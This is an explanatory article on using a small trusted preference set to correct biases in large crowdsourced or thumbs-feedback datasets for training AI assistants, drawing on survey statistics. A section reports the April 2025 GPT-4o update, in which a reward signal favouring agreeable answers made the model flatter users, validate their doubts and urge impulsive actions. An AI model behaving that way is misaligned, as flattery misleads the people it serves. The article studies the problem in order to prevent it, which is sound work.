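# Using a small trusted preference set to correct a large crowdsourced one

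## Preference data from crowds and from trusted raters

Preference data are records of which of two AI answers a person judged better. Developers use them to train AI assistants in qualities that nobody has been able to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. A company with a popular product can gather millions of these judgments from its users, and crowdworkers or an AI judge can supply more at modest cost. This large collection is called the crowd set. Its judgments come from whoever happened to give them, and they can be consistently biased in one direction. Some developers therefore also pay for a trusted set, a small collection of careful judgments used as the standard for correcting the crowd set. The correction aims at a target judgment, which is the verdict of particular people on a particular question over a particular range of prompts.

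Survey statisticians have worked on a closely related problem for decades. They often have a large volunteer sample and a small random one, and want to know what the whole population thinks. Much, but not all, of their experience applies to preference data.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a rater judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer. Trainers call the preferred answer "chosen", even though both answers in a pair can be wrong. Lambert, in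 *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, cautions that "chosen" means only "better than the alternative shown".

Paid raters often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which trainers usually reduce to a win or loss. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract for such data at about $500,000. Live products more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is not strictly a preference pair but can also be used for training.

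To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, s, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so comparisons can measure only relative quality.

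A reward model is a language model that outputs a score for an answer instead of text. Trainers adjust it until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then have the assistant write answers, score them with the reward model, and train the assistant to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the assistant being trained and its probability under a frozen reference copy, and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the pairs directly.

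The standard formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can produce an assistant poorly aligned with the people it is meant for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the trouble with easily collected feedback when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but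 users' clicks can also favour agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who knew the company's written specification of model behavior well reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model.

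The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence is qualitative and A/B test results look good. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in future.

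OpenAI changed several things at once in the update and gives no figure for how much of the damage the thumbs data caused. The A/B tests missed the fault because they relied on much the same kind of immediate user reaction as the new training signal. The testers offered a second opinion from a different source, but their feeling that something was off wasn't enough to work out how far to turn down a signal, or on which prompts. A trusted set is meant to provide that second opinion as data that a training team can use to calculate these adjustments.

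### Noise and bias

More clicks would probably not have fixed the update. Suppose two answers are equally good by the target judgment, so ideal raters would split evenly, but crowd raters pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. With 50 judgments, the observed share will typically land within about 7 percentage points of 60%, and with a million, within 0.05 points. This random scatter is noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, but the gap between 60% and 50% is bias, which more judgments don't reduce. A reward model that fits these labels gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.4 higher, and training then repeatedly pushes the assistant to earn that extra reward.

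Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, note that confidence intervals around a biased estimate miss the truth more often as the sample grows. For example, if the true rate is 50% but the biased estimate is 60%, a 95% interval from 50 judgments would run from about 46% to 74% and still contain the true rate. With a million judgments, the interval would run from 59.9% to 60.1% and miss it. A million biased judgments may therefore be no more accurate than a much smaller random sample.

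Random carelessness does less harm. If raters flip a coin on one pair in five, an answer that would win 80% of attentive comparisons wins 74%. The better answer still comes out ahead, but its lead in log-odds falls from about 1.4 to 1.05.

Inconsistent raters' errors do not always cancel out, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a stock greeting. That looks like random noise, but in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the consistent annotators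 were right, since a person can be consistently too strict.

Agreement between raters does not prove that they are accurate. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They argue that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept or all following an ambiguous instruction in the same way. So a crowdsourced set with high agreement still needs to be compared with something outside it.

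### Who answered, and how they answered

Selection bias arises because the people who answered differ from the people whose judgment the developer wants. Label bias is systematic error in how raters answered, regardless of who they are.

Thumbs data illustrate selection bias well. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that users mostly click when an answer delighted them or, more often, when something broke. It cites a deployed system in which the raw feedback put the share of satisfactory answers at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. Even if every click were honest, a true 83% would look like 34% if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier technical disclosure of the correction method, though, not a direct measurement. The paper's new experiments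 used simulated feedback, and the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points, depending on how much selection was built in. These results show how much error this kind of selection can cause, but not how strong the selection is in a given product.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined label bias in 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list format, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may simply have been better, so the researchers also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as they could. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between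 feature and choice. For a reward model, the correlation was +0.36. Reward models seem to learn cues from their training labels that people do not endorse when they see those cues in isolation.

Lists were a partial exception, since the reward models and the human majority disagreed about them in only about 15% of cases, which suggests that many people do like lists. The preference for length is similarly hard to interpret. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that an AI annotator told only to prefer the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the excess may come from lazy habit, and some may come from longer answers containing more of what the user needed.

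Whether a preference for lists or length counts as label bias thus depends on the target judgment. A fondness for lists is relevant to a developer who wants to know what users enjoy reading, but it distorts the labels for one who wants to know which answer is more accurate. Selection bias and label bias also need different corrections. Giving more weight to under-represented raters can reduce selection bias, but it doesn't correct a habit that all the raters share. Correcting that requires someone to judge the answers by a better standard.

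### Random samples and volunteers

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back, and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. Baker and colleagues recall that the magazine had called every previous election since 1920 correctly. The 1936 failure, and another by the leading pollsters in 1948, helped persuade public pollsters to adopt probability samples.

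In a probability sample, the researcher selects people by chance from a list that covers the population, and each person has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In a nonprobability sample, people select themselves or have an unknown chance of selection. Opt-in web panels are nonprobability samples, and so are the users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys of about 5,000 American adults each, conducted in 2021, with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources. Pew weighted all six the same way. The three randomly recruited panels missed the benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the three opt-in samples by 5.8. Selection accounted for only part of the extra error. About 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no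 questions, against 1 to 2% in the random panels, which Pew attributes to people who made little or no effort to answer truthfully. The random panels had a bias of their own on voter turnout, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically engaged people are more willing to join. The opt-in samples came within 3 points.

Random samples are slow and expensive, so survey researchers pair a small one with a large opt-in survey. Both surveys include the same background questions, and researchers compare the answers to find which groups are overrepresented in the opt-in survey and estimate how likely each volunteer was to take part. They then give more weight to volunteers from groups that rarely sign up. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) offers a general framework for inference from such paired samples. The approach depends on the background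 questions capturing whatever makes volunteers different, and often they do not. Baker and colleagues report a review of eight studies in which adjustments removed at most about three-fifths of the bias and sometimes increased it.

### Where preference labels differ from survey answers

Labelling looks much like filling in a web survey. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that both basically need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. Shortcuts and question order can distort both labels and survey answers.

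However, a survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while preference data are used to train a reward model that must also work on prompts nobody has labelled. A correction that gets the overall average right can still leave the model wrong about medical questions or poems. A preference dataset is also a sample of prompts and answers, not only of people, and the answers change whenever the developer trains a new version of the model.

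The developer has one advantage over the survey researcher: the trusted set contains the labels of interest, so the developer can compare trusted and crowd verdicts. A reference survey normally lacks the main question. If it included that question, *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) notes, researchers could draw their conclusions from the reference survey directly. The crowd set remains useful to the developer because a few thousand trusted pairs may be enough to estimate an average but far too few to train a reward model on everything that users ask.

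The analogy with surveys is weakest when it comes to what the answers are about. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while a preference label may record a taste (which of two poems pleases more), a judgment of quality (which explanation is clearer) or a report of fact (who is president). Raters are the authorities on their own tastes, so the remaining question is whether the right mix of people took part. That mix hardly matters for questions of fact, where a perfectly representative sample of the public could do worse than one person with a reference book. Quality is harder to handle because some raters know the relevant standards better than others, yet competent people also disagree about how to trade brevity against completeness. A single pair can involve all three. The answer naming Ramaphosa was correct, longer and more cautious than its rival, and the label does not record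 which of these led the user to choose it.

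## Deciding whose judgment the trusted set represents

Correcting the crowd's labels with a trusted set moves them toward someone's judgment, so a developer has to decide whose judgment to use before measuring any bias. An experiment on empathy shows how much this choice matters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal trouble and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models rated the support on 21 measures, such as whether it validated the other person's emotions.

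The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures, so by the experts' standard they overrated empathy. They also agreed with the experts rather poorly, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as another expert. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd.

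However, one of the four datasets also contained ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of its nine measures, the crowd's ratings matched these recipients' ratings better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. On those measures, correcting the crowd toward the experts would have made the data worse for a developer who wanted to know what feels supportive to the recipient. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. Still, the ratings alone show only that the groups differ, and calling that difference the crowd's bias assumes that another group is the standard.

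### Four candidates for the target judgment

The developer can base the trusted set on the judgment of experts in the subject, raters trained on its own written policy, a representative sample of the people affected, or the crowd itself after more time or information.

The people affected have to live with the assistant, and nobody has better authority on matters of taste. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which develops a method for bringing public input into training, starts from evidence that language models express the values of only a limited slice of society. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, that YouGov recruited in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts, including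 answers that leaned toward opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and individualist, a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores.

A representative sample is a poor judge of facts, though, and "the people affected" is hard to define. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, lists the company training the model, its customers, their end users and the broader population, and concludes that nobody can train a system that suits them all. A representative sample also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will represent everyone in it. Suppose 70% of people prefer a secular reply to a message about grief and 30% prefer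 a religious one. A reward model that fits these labels will score the secular reply higher, so training pushes the assistant toward it for everyone, and the 30% may never get the reply they wanted.

Experts are the natural choice when a question has a right answer or an established standard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how often experts agree. The three, all doctoral students, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves as annotators. For two of the tasks, they also recruited a total of five specialists with doctorates, each of whom labelled 20 texts. Specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the ten texts per task where the language models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the ten where the models agreed least. Random guessing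 between two labels would produce 50% agreement.

The crowdworkers matched the specialists 68% of the time on the easy texts and 66% on the contested ones. Specialists' agreement with one another fell much further, from 93% on the easy texts to 60% on the contested ones. That drop is large, though with five specialists and 40 texts, small differences such as the one between 66% and 60% mean little, and classifying a text is not the same as choosing between two answers. Correcting the crowd toward experts makes sense for the easy texts, but on the contested ones the developer would mostly be correcting the crowd toward the judgment of whichever expert was hired.

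Experts can also find it hard to explain their standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Before any adjustment, the model gave the same score as one expert 34% of the time and the same score as another 2% of the time. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the information used to adjust the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine. This is weak evidence about how experts think, because they wrote down their criteria after scoring and the adjustment method may handle written criteria badly. Still, it suggests that a developer should collect experts' verdicts and not rely on their descriptions of how they judge.

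Training raters on a clear written policy helps them judge consistently. In one of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, a codebook with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases raised agreement among the three students from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale similar to kappa. The students were relabelling the same texts, so familiarity may explain part of the gain, but most of the recent language models also agreed with them more after the change. A written policy can also be made public. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's written specification of model behaviour, argues that legible rules give more people something concrete to examine, question and improve.

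Even good rules leave some cases to the rater's judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters to judges, who must use discretion when principles conflict or do not settle a case. They imagine a user who reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. Three raters may all want the reply to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing alarm, yet choose different replies because they rank these aims differently. In two widely used safety datasets, they found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. A policy therefore narrows the range of judgments, but raters still apply their own priorities within that range, and the judgments the policy does determine reflect the developer's view.

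OpenAI's early work relied heavily on the developer's own judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured labelers' accuracy by how often they chose the summary the researchers preferred, which was about 73% of the time. Taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI screened labelers for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers. Labelers with different but defensible preferences were therefore less likely to be hired, so later agreement between labelers and researchers is poor evidence that other people shared the researchers' preferences.

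The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model reflects its labelers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It also reflects the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward its own networks. The paper does not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

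The remaining candidate is the crowd's own judgment after more time or information. Using it holds people only to standards they accept themselves, so no outside group's values replace theirs. But careful reflection costs money, someone has to choose the information, and the crowd may be the wrong group to begin with, a problem that more time to think does not solve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, warns that if the people who labelled the training data also evaluate the model, good results show that it has learned to satisfy them, but not that their evaluations capture what the developers care about.

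A developer can use different targets for different kinds of prompt. Experts could set the standard for drug doses, a representative sample for the tone of a condolence message, and policy-trained raters for requests that the developer has legal reasons to refuse. The developer needs to choose the target for each kind of prompt before seeing the crowd's answers. Otherwise, it could pick whichever standard confirms what it already suspected about the crowd's errors.

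### Inattention, missing information and values

Even with a fixed target, the crowd and the trusted raters can disagree for different reasons, one of which is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who had twice scored a reply that repeated the prompt word for word, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The participant probably had not read the reply when giving it 47.

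An attentive rater can still lack relevant knowledge. Someone without medical training, for example, may not notice that a recommended dose is dangerous. Raters may also interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is more "helpful", one person may look for information and another for comfort, and both may answer accurately by their own reading.

Finally, people can read the same answers, understand the same question, know the same facts and still want different things. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one.

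A developer can reasonably treat inattention and missing information as error. A rater who clicked without reading, or who did not know that the dose was dangerous, would normally accept the correction, so the corrected label is closer to what the rater wanted. Someone who wants the religious reply would not accept having their label reversed. The developer may still have good reasons to override a preference, such as the law or harm to people who have no say in the conversation, but these reasons are legal or moral, and collecting more trusted labels cannot establish them. Overriding a difference of values means preferring some people's values to others', and a developer who calls this bias correction avoids having to defend that choice.

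Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that the field routinely makes this mistake, treating disagreement as noise and erasing legitimate differences. They are right that a statistical model which assumes one correct answer will count every minority view as a mistake. But some disagreement is noise. On the easy texts in the political science experiment, crowdworkers agreed with one another only 60% of the time, while specialists agreed 93% of the time, and deep differences in values are unlikely to explain that gap.

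### Asking the crowd again

A developer can find out how much of the gap is error by asking the crowd again under better conditions. It should choose the pairs at random from those both groups have judged, because if it chose only pairs on which the groups disagreed, some of the disagreement would disappear the second time by chance alone. It then assigns crowd raters at random to different conditions.

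Suppose the crowd originally picked the more flattering answer 60% of the time and the trusted raters picked it 40% of the time. The second round might go like this:

| Condition in the second round | Crowd raters choosing the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| Same question, same conditions | 60% |
| More time and higher pay | 55% |
| More time, higher pay and relevant facts | 45% |

In this invented example, repetition alone changes nothing, extra time closes 5 points of the 20-point gap, and facts close another 10. The developer could reasonably treat those 15 points as error. The last 5 may reflect values, and the developer should not correct them without a separate argument. It should also examine each kind of prompt separately, because the gap could close for medical questions but remain for religious ones.

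Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, ran a similar experiment within a single crowd. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using a tool that recorded each rater's own uncertainty separately from disagreement between raters. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, added context reduced individual uncertainty by 21.4% on word pairs and 25.7% on toxicity. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines produced by group deliberation reduced disagreement by 22.2% on word pairs and 11.2% on toxicity. Deliberation helped less with toxicity, where values matter more, although two tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.1% on word pairs and 3.5% on toxicity, which suggests that information can make people more certain of opposite conclusions.

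Giving annotators more context can also make their answers more accurate. In *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people include links in social media posts, annotators at first agreed only weakly (kappa 0.22). The researchers repeated the task with part of the surrounding thread visible, using the same five workers and five new ones, and report more accurate annotation. Adding new workers was a sensible precaution, because the original five might have improved through practice.

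The test can mislead, since the gap may close only because raters have worked out what the developer wants to hear. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in insecure jobs who comply rather than give their honest opinion because they fear losing pay. Hiding the trusted verdict from raters helps, but the facts chosen for their briefing can still reveal it. For example, a briefing that describes the dangers of flattery but leaves out the comfort some users take from it will push raters to judge flattery more harshly.

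A gap that persists is also ambiguous. Some of the crowdworkers in the empathy study had received an hour of training, yet they still fell short of the experts' level of agreement on a question as simple as whether a reply explored the other person's feelings. The training may have been too short, or the crowdworkers may have had a different idea of what counts as exploring. For the same reason, the developer should also have its trusted raters reconsider their ratings after reading the crowd's reasons. If they move toward the crowd, the original gap was partly their error. If neither group changes its ratings, the test cannot settle whose values should prevail, even if it was run perfectly.

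### Whether there is a preference to measure

Asking raters the same question again makes sense only if they already have a view on it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on many questions they don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have come up with one because they were asked.

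Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes. They distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems salient, from artifacts of faulty measurement, such as a misread task, and from genuine preferences. Of 44 cases they examined in PRISM in which a participant had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

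If this is typical, careful collection won't fix the trusted set, because paying people more doesn't give them opinions they lack. The two groups might appear to differ in values only because they noticed different things.

But the 44 cases were all chosen because they were inconsistent, so they show how raters fail but not how often. In about 80% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar PRISM items that the same person had rated, the two scores were less than 15 points apart. Scores out of 100 can also drift even when a person would always choose the same answer in a direct comparison. Unstable choices can still be informative. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score difference of about 1.1.

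Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such weak preferences can be defensible, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The remaining dispute is over why raters' judgments vary. The average of a rater's judgments describes something real about that person if they waver between valuing balance and valuing directness, but it partly reflects how the questions were presented if the order of the answers or an irrelevant change of wording alters the verdict.

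The objection is therefore weak for everyday comparisons of quality but fairly strong for contested moral questions. A developer can check whether it applies to their own data with little extra work by showing the trusted raters some pairs twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. If the raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict the crowd, their judgments don't provide a standard for correcting it.

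### When the values really do differ

One option is to combine conflicting preferences by a rule the developer states in advance. This requires data showing who disagrees about what, but most preference datasets have only one rater per prompt. An exception is Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Only 2,215 of the annotators belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so the full dataset is not a representative sample. The researchers also deliberately varied the answers, because a language model's ordinary answers often left out traditional values, which would have prevented annotators from choosing answers that reflected them.

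The rule can also govern whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer that uses AI guesses for most people's preferences and can afford human labels for only some. They give each person a score, U, for how accurately the training labels capture that person's preferences. The value of another human label is then approximately proportional to:

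expected reduction in error × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here w is the priority weight the developer assigns to a person, and ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people whom the data represent badly. At ρ = 1, equal improvements count equally for people with the same weight. At ρ = −5, which the researchers tested, the same improvement counts about four times as much for someone with a U of 0.6 as for someone with a U of 0.9.

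With that setting and double weight for a priority group, human labels on 20% of comparisons closed 75 to 86% of the average gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. However, the "people" were simulated personas and the priority group was a random tenth of them, so real groups may not gain as much. The formula does not determine what w and ρ should be, but the developer has to write them down to use it, so others can dispute them.

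Another option is to train separate models, or one model that adapts to different groups. The InstructGPT paper suggests this, but notes that a model built for one group may still affect everyone else. This approach suits differences in tone or religious outlook better than disagreements about whether to help someone harm a third party. It also divides the trusted set. With five equal groups, each has a fifth of the trusted pairs, and the random error in each group's estimate is about 2.2 times as large as it would be with the full set.

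The developer can also choose one group's judgment and disclose the choice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the company's Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. The company still decided which changes to make, so the target remained its own policy, checked against public opinion. A developer that builds a trusted set could go further and disclose who the raters were, what question they answered, and on what share of prompts their verdict replaced one that most of the crowd still held after seeing the facts.

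## Drawing the trusted sample and measuring the crowd's bias

After choosing the target judgment, a developer needs to measure how far the crowd's labels are from it. The crowd set alone isn't enough for this, because even a million votes don't show how users who didn't vote would have voted, or how a more careful rater would have judged the same answers. The developer also needs trusted labels on pairs comparable with the crowd's, and how it chooses those pairs determines what it can learn from them.

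### Why more votes do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how the error of a sample depends on its size. Suppose that N people could answer a question and a fraction f of them do. Then:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and asking one person is enough. The middle term shrinks as more of the population answers, and reaches zero when everyone does. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer would be. For thumbs data, the population is every response users saw, and ρ is close to zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click.

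The formula follows from algebra alone, so it needs no assumption about why people respond. Each person has a marker R, equal to 1 if they answered and 0 if they did not. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance between R and the answers, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and substituting √(f(1 − f)) for the standard deviation of R gives the formula.

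In a random sample, chance keeps ρ to roughly 1/√N, which is tiny in a large population. When people select themselves, ρ can be much larger. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that polls had gathered answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and that exactly half the electorate supported Donald Trump. If 0.95% of his supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, ρ would be only −0.005, but the polls would show his support at 47.5%. Meng estimated a gap in response rates of about this size from a large election survey after the result was known.

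That error of 2.5 points is typical of a random sample of 400 people, so the effective sample size of the 2.3 million answers is about 400. Someone who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points. In general, the effective sample size is approximately:

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

If half of all eligible voters answered and ρ were 0.05, their 115 million answers would also be worth no more than 400 random ones. Reducing ρ helps much more than collecting more answers of the same kind. A 20% cut in ρ raises the effective sample size by 56%.

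Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in it has R = 1. Meng needed the election result to calculate it. A developer has no official count of what people prefer, so they have to use a trusted sample instead.

### A test with vaccination records

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 responses per wave and was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by Axios and Ipsos was about 4 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In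 April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for estimating the national vaccination rate was below 10.

The Facebook survey did not weight its respondents by education or race, which explains part of its error. But Household Pulse weighted by both, and it also started with a random draw of addresses. It could reach only the households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, about 81% of them, and those households then decided whether to respond. Random selection keeps a sample representative only if the people selected respond. A developer faces the same problem when trusted raters can skip pairs, since they may skip the long or difficult ones. If they skip 100 of 1,000 pairs, the measured bias could fall anywhere in a 10-point range, depending on the missing verdicts.

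Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), from the team behind the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overstated vaccination, but they object to judging it by one number because they had designed it to detect changes and local outbreaks. They found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. An early version of the critique had put the survey's effective sample size at 20.

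Later work supports them on this point. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the American survey had a median effective sample size of 15 for the vaccination rate but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. In India, the same survey's roughly 25,000 weekly responses were equivalent to about 2 random responses for the rate and 1,900 for the change. A bias that stays the same each week cancels out when researchers subtract one week's figure from the next.

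Preference data can behave in a similar way. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) ranked six language models using MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and experts judged the same pairs. Both groups' labels produced the same order. This was partly luck, because switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and Jha calculates that such shifts would reorder a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. A reward model also learns from individual labels. If the crowd favours long answers equally on every prompt, a developer can still use the crowd's votes to compare two prompts, but the reward model will learn to favour length.

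Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection is more serious for preference data. Meng's formula describes who answers and, as Meng acknowledges, assumes that their recorded answers can be trusted. If half of a population is vaccinated, but an interviewer is so intimidating that everyone in a random sample claims to be, putting the 50-point error into the formula would make the sample look badly self-selected. If instead only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question and answer it backwards, the survey reports the correct 50% by accident. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of the total error whether to correct selection bias or label bias.

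### Three ways to link the samples

The most informative design is to have the trusted raters judge pairs that the crowd has also judged. Take a developer with a crowd set of 100,000 pairs, each containing a longer and a shorter answer. The crowd prefers the longer one in 64% of them. The developer picks 1,000 of the pairs at random and asks trusted raters to judge them without seeing the crowd's votes:

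| | Trusted raters prefer longer | Trusted raters prefer shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd prefers longer** | 450 | 180 | 630 |
| **Crowd prefers shorter** | 80 | 290 | 370 |
| **Total** | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

On these double-labelled pairs, the crowd prefers the longer answer 63% of the time and the trusted raters 53% of the time, so the crowd's bias toward length is 10 points. The crowd's rate in the full set is 64%, and a 1-point difference between the sample and the full set is consistent with chance. A difference of 5 or 6 points would have suggested a problem with the draw.

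A random sample of 25 trusted labels would typically miss the trusted raters' overall rate by 10 points, so the 100,000 crowd labels alone are about as useful as 25 trusted ones for estimating that rate.

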